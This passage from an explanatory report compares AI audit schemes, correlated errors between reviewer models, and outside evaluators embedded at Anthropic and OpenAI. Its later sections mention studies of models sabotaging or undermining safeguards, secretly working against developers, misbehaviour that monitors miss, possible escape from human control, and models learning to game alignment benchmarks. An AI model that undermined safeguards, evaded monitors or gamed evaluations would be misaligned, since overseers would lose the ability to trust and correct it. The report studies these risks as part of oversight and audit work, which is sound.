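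A weaker second reviewer can therefore catch more of the first reviewer's errors than a stronger one would. By Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula, two leading models that are each wrong 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, would both be wrong on 4.8% of cases. A leading model and an open-weight model that is wrong 34% of the time would both be wrong on 3.6%. But the weaker model would raise many more false alarms.

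*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found a similar benefit from variety. Two reviews of the same kind found 64 of 150 known errors. Replacing one with a review by a different model raised the total to 85, still fewer than two independent reviewers with the same individual catch rates would have found.

Reviewers can make the same errors without sharing any software, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict. Similarly, a person and a model may both misread a smudged invoice. A fixed rule that compares the payment with the supplier's electronic order would avoid that problem.

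It is unclear how independent fixed rules and model judges are in practice. The medical experiment is encouraging, but *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a study that found correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 within all 15 pairs of safeguards it could measure. Only one of the seven safeguards in that study was a model judge, and none was a set of handwritten rules. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a key unanswered question whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

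Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how shared weaknesses could affect an internal audit. In their example, the audit team uses a second agent from the same model family as the first and relies on the provider's logs. They conclude that the audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults the first agent had missed among the two types that such logs can show, and none of the other two types.

The 5.9% detection rate is calculated from assumed parameters, not measured. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a shared cause, so the second agent catches 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, which gives 5.9%. With other plausible values for the proportion of misses with a shared cause and for the reporting rate, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation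 leaves out anything the human auditors would find themselves.

An auditor can measure how much a particular pair of reviewers' misses overlap. Out of 380 seeded errors, the invoice agent's check would miss about 38 when it ran. The auditor could give those 38 to the second reviewer, mixed with correct invoices so that it could not succeed by flagging everything. The second reviewer would catch about 34 of the 38 if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, but about 19 if the misses had a correlation of 0.44.

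## What current audit schemes require and who argues for which test

A company that buys an AI agent may ask the vendor for a certificate or an auditor's report instead of testing the agent with seeded errors or examining thousands of its actions. The value of that certificate or report depends on whether the auditor read the vendor's documents, judged the design of its controls, checked that the controls operated, or tested what the agent did.

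### What each scheme examines

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. To get a certificate, a company has to assess its AI risks, choose controls, monitor the results and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can leave some out if it explains why. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates. Their auditors review the documents first, then look for evidence that staff follow the procedures. They return every year and repeat the full audit after three years.

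If a company used the invoice agent, these auditors might confirm that someone is responsible for monitoring the second check and reviews its results each month. They would not have to estimate how often the check skips an invoice or to look for wrong payments, so the company could meet the requirements for its certificate and still send out 49 wrong payments a month.

A SOC 2 audit deals more directly with individual controls. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and results. *Can We Truly Audit AI?*, by the American accounting and consulting firm LBMC, recommends that companies with existing Type 2 audits add their AI systems to the scope. Buyers should check which topics a report covers, because security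 is compulsory but processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, is optional. A report without it may not cover the second check.

ISAE 3000 is an international standard for assurance on almost anything other than past financial statements. It does not fix what the auditor examines, but requires suitable criteria for judging it. The auditor can give limited assurance or reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. A company could therefore ask for assurance on either of these claims about the invoice agent:

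- The second check ran on at least 99% of June's invoices. This is a claim about a control, and it is false. The auditor could refute it by matching the check's log with the payments.
- No more than 0.1% of June's payments were wrong. This is a claim about outputs, and it is true. A clean random sample of about 3,000 payments would support it with 95% confidence, but a sample of that size would be clean only 23% of the time, because the agent does make some errors.

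An auditor can thus give assurance on outputs under ISAE 3000 as well as on controls.

AIUC-1 is a standard written specifically for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for them, launched it in 2025. It combines an audit of controls with outside tests at least every three months, which cover areas such as hallucinations, resistance to attack and unsafe use of tools. Of the schemes here, it comes closest to the combined audit of the invoice agent. But the tests only show how the agent behaves on cases the testers choose, so they don't measure how many of last month's payments were wrong.

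Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the law's requirements. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, but paying invoices is not. For credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. It reviews its quality management system and technical documentation, and checks that its development process and later monitoring match the documentation. The Act also requires providers to test the outputs of high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance, but no outsider has to repeat those tests. An outside body assesses some biometric systems and can run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. Amendments in 2026 postponed the requirements for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

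New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, by contrast requires employers that use an automated tool to screen job applicants to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex and ethnic group, then divides each share by the highest one to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

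The law does not require any test of controls, such as whether recruiters check the tool's rejections. It doesn't set a minimum ratio either, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether any individual rejection was right, so the audit doesn't show whether the tool picks good candidates. The ratio is also unreliable in small samples. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. If 100 men and 100 women applied and the tool gave each applicant a 10% chance of selection, the lower selection rate divided by the higher would fall below 0.8 by chance about 59% of the time.

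| Scheme | Documents | Control design | Control operation | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the management system | Not required |
| SOC 2, Type 1 | Yes | Yes, on one date | No | No |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, over a period | Not required |
| ISAE 3000 engagement | Depends on the claim | Depends on the claim | Depends on the claim | Depends on the claim |
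| AIUC-1 certificate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on test cases |
| EU AI Act, provider's own assessment | Yes | Yes | Partly | Provider's own tests |
| EU AI Act, outside body | Yes | Yes | Yes, in periodic audits | Extra tests if needed |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | No | No | Yes, selection rates by group |

### How the schemes have performed

The New York law has the clearest record, and it is poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether their tool is covered, and some may have no such tool.

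The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The two studies show that a law requiring output tests achieves little if employers can decide they are exempt and officials rarely check. Neither study shows that the bias audits were wrong.

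AI certificates are too new to have a comparable record. The research on restated company accounts drew on about six years of failures, whereas AIUC-1 has existed for little more than a year. Auditors also can't assume that certified companies make fewer errors just because they have better documents, as the cases of PIP and the Peanut Corporation of America showed.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many organisations test their controls. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. About 37% had an AI governance policy, and 34% of those regularly audited for AI that staff used without approval, which is about 13% of the total. Organisations that have had a breach may be worse than average at auditing. A search for unapproved AI tests only one control, and does not show whether an approved agent's spending limit works. KPMG's March 2026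 survey of finance leaders measured how ready they felt for assurance, not how many tested controls.

### The arguments for each kind of test

LBMC argues most firmly for testing controls. It says outside auditors cannot give reasonable assurance on generative AI's output, because the output can vary, but they can give it on the controls around the AI. For example, they could confirm that the prompt is protected from tampering, or that people reviewed the output as the company's rules require.

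An auditor can still sample last month's payments, because they no longer vary. LBMC's argument is stronger for outputs that have no agreed right answer, such as a contract summary, and for outputs the agent has not yet produced. LBMC's alternative also has a weakness, because people can complete every required review and still miss most of the errors, as the testers in Anthropic's study did.

*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in KPMG's Dutch magazine Compact, argues for testing AI systems directly. ISO/IEC 42006 covers audits of management systems, not the assurance of individual AI systems, so the article considers a certificate insufficient for the assurance that the AI Act requires. It recommends combining "qualitative" tests of how a company develops, governs and monitors a system with "quantitative" tests of the system's behaviour. Its example is a fictional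 lender whose AI approves some applicants, rejects others and refers the rest to staff. Without knowing how the model works inside, an auditor could give that system difficult applications and check whether it treats similar applicants consistently.

Such tests go out of date. A company with 200 agents that each change models every three months would need 800 system audits a year to cover every version. An audit of the management system can instead check whether the company retests its agents after each change. Auditors also have no agreed criteria for what to test. Compact recommends adapting criteria to each system and acknowledges that this could make audits inconsistent, so it advises auditors to start from recognised frameworks and explain their choices. That helps readers understand an audit, but two auditors could still reach different conclusions about the same agent.

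KPMG's Belgian firm warns internal auditors against assuming that strong governance makes AI trustworthy, since many risks arise in the systems themselves, such as poor data and inaccurate predictions. It recommends three kinds of audit, covering governance, readiness for the AI Act, and selected AI systems. The audits of selected systems use both tests of controls and statistical tests of the model.

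KPMG would typically audit governance first. This helps because auditors can't test an agent that is missing from the company's inventory. But problems in individual systems may go unnoticed in the meantime. If the governance audit took three months, the invoice agent would make about 150 wrong payments before anyone examined it. A company could avoid some of this delay by testing its riskiest known agents while it compiles the inventory. It would need people who can do the tests, and KPMG notes that many internal audit departments lack the skills.

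LBMC and KPMG have a commercial interest in the dispute. LBMC recommends adding AI to SOC 2 audits and sells AI governance services, while KPMG recommends testing models and offers staff to do it. Compact and KPMG's Belgian firm belong to the same network, so their agreement is not independent support for the combined approach.

Academic researchers who do not sell audits to the same customers have reached similar conclusions. In *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023), Mökander, Schuett and colleagues propose separate audits of the company that develops a model, of the model before release, and of each application built on it. They argue that none of these audits is enough alone and that the results of each should inform the others. For instance, an audit of a developer cannot show what happens after a customer connects the developer's model to a payment system.

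Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs may miss flaws that would be visible from a model's internal workings, or from documents about its training and earlier tests. But giving auditors this wider access can expose trade secrets, and a company that buys an agent usually can't grant it because the developer holds the model.

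### Reviews of AI developers

The companies that develop the most advanced models publish safety policies that specify which dangerous abilities would require which safeguards. *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2024) proposes that each company have auditors who report to its board instead of its managers. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that outsiders assess whether a company follows its own policy. Both proposals would mainly test controls. Outsiders have less to lose by reporting a failure, but they may leak sensitive information. A compliance review also takes the policy as given, so a company with a weak policy could pass.

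METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has gradually obtained better evidence. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models, METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's assessment relied on. Auditors call this inquiry, the weakest kind of evidence, but METR also received sample data and internal documents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, so it could test the models' behaviour directly.

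In a more extensive review from August to October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

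METR used this access to review a claim Anthropic had made about its own risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator working inside a company can therefore disagree with it in public, but outsiders have difficulty checking the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

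### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices and have access similar to that of the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides which passages fall into those categories.

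Such access could support both kinds of test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that embedded evaluators should verify that a company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and training processes. Verifying safety practices is a test of controls, and the evaluators could do it by inspecting internal records instead of relying on a checklist. To assess alignment, they would also have to examine what the models do.

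Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the company, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's disagreement over the warning threshold is some evidence that it can still be critical. But both sides considered that risk low, and the disagreement doesn't show what would happen if METR's findings threatened a major product.

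Payment raises a separate problem. METR took no money for its eleven-week review, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. EconoTimes says Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on government support for evaluators by 15 December 2026.

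### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside organisations that will work inside the company. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic, but the terms show what kind of test each can perform. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the organisations have published some themselves.

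| Assessor | What it will examine | Closest kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards in tests or in internal use | Output test |
| Apollo Research | Whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts | Test of controls |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its monitors may have missed | Output test |
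| METR, by preliminary agreement | How well a monitor works | Test of controls |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Test of controls |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Neither, mainly a service to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's two assessments could complement each other as output tests and seeded errors do for the invoice agent. In the first, METR can sample attempts at tasks from the training run. If the model misbehaved in one of every 10,000 attempts, METR would need to sample about 30,000 at random for a 95% chance of including a case, so its freedom to choose and refine its own searches matters a great deal. In the second, METR can measure what the monitor misses without waiting for a rare event.

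Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in December. Transluce, a nonprofit, will receive selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier runs and access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. It can also run some of its own tests, which allows a limited form of re-performance. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it may publish only results about models that OpenAI has released.

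Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Financial auditors also need more than inquiry, so asking for corroboration is reasonable. But if no other evidence existed, OpenAI could keep a true statement out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

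NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) explains that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that outsiders could exploit, but in an audit the assessor should still report that the flaw existed and for how long, because the control was not working during that period.

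### Claims that an auditor could disprove

Even with unlimited access, evaluators would not know what counts as a pass. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the investigation of OpenAI's July incident, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers do not make standardised claims about safety, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark.

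Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that, even before such methods exist, developers could state specific safety claims and evaluators could try to verify or disprove them and publish the results. This resembles an ISAE 3000 engagement, which also depends on a claim and suitable criteria. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to undermine safeguards during internal use. This claim, like the claim that a manager approves every large payment, is easier to disprove than to support.
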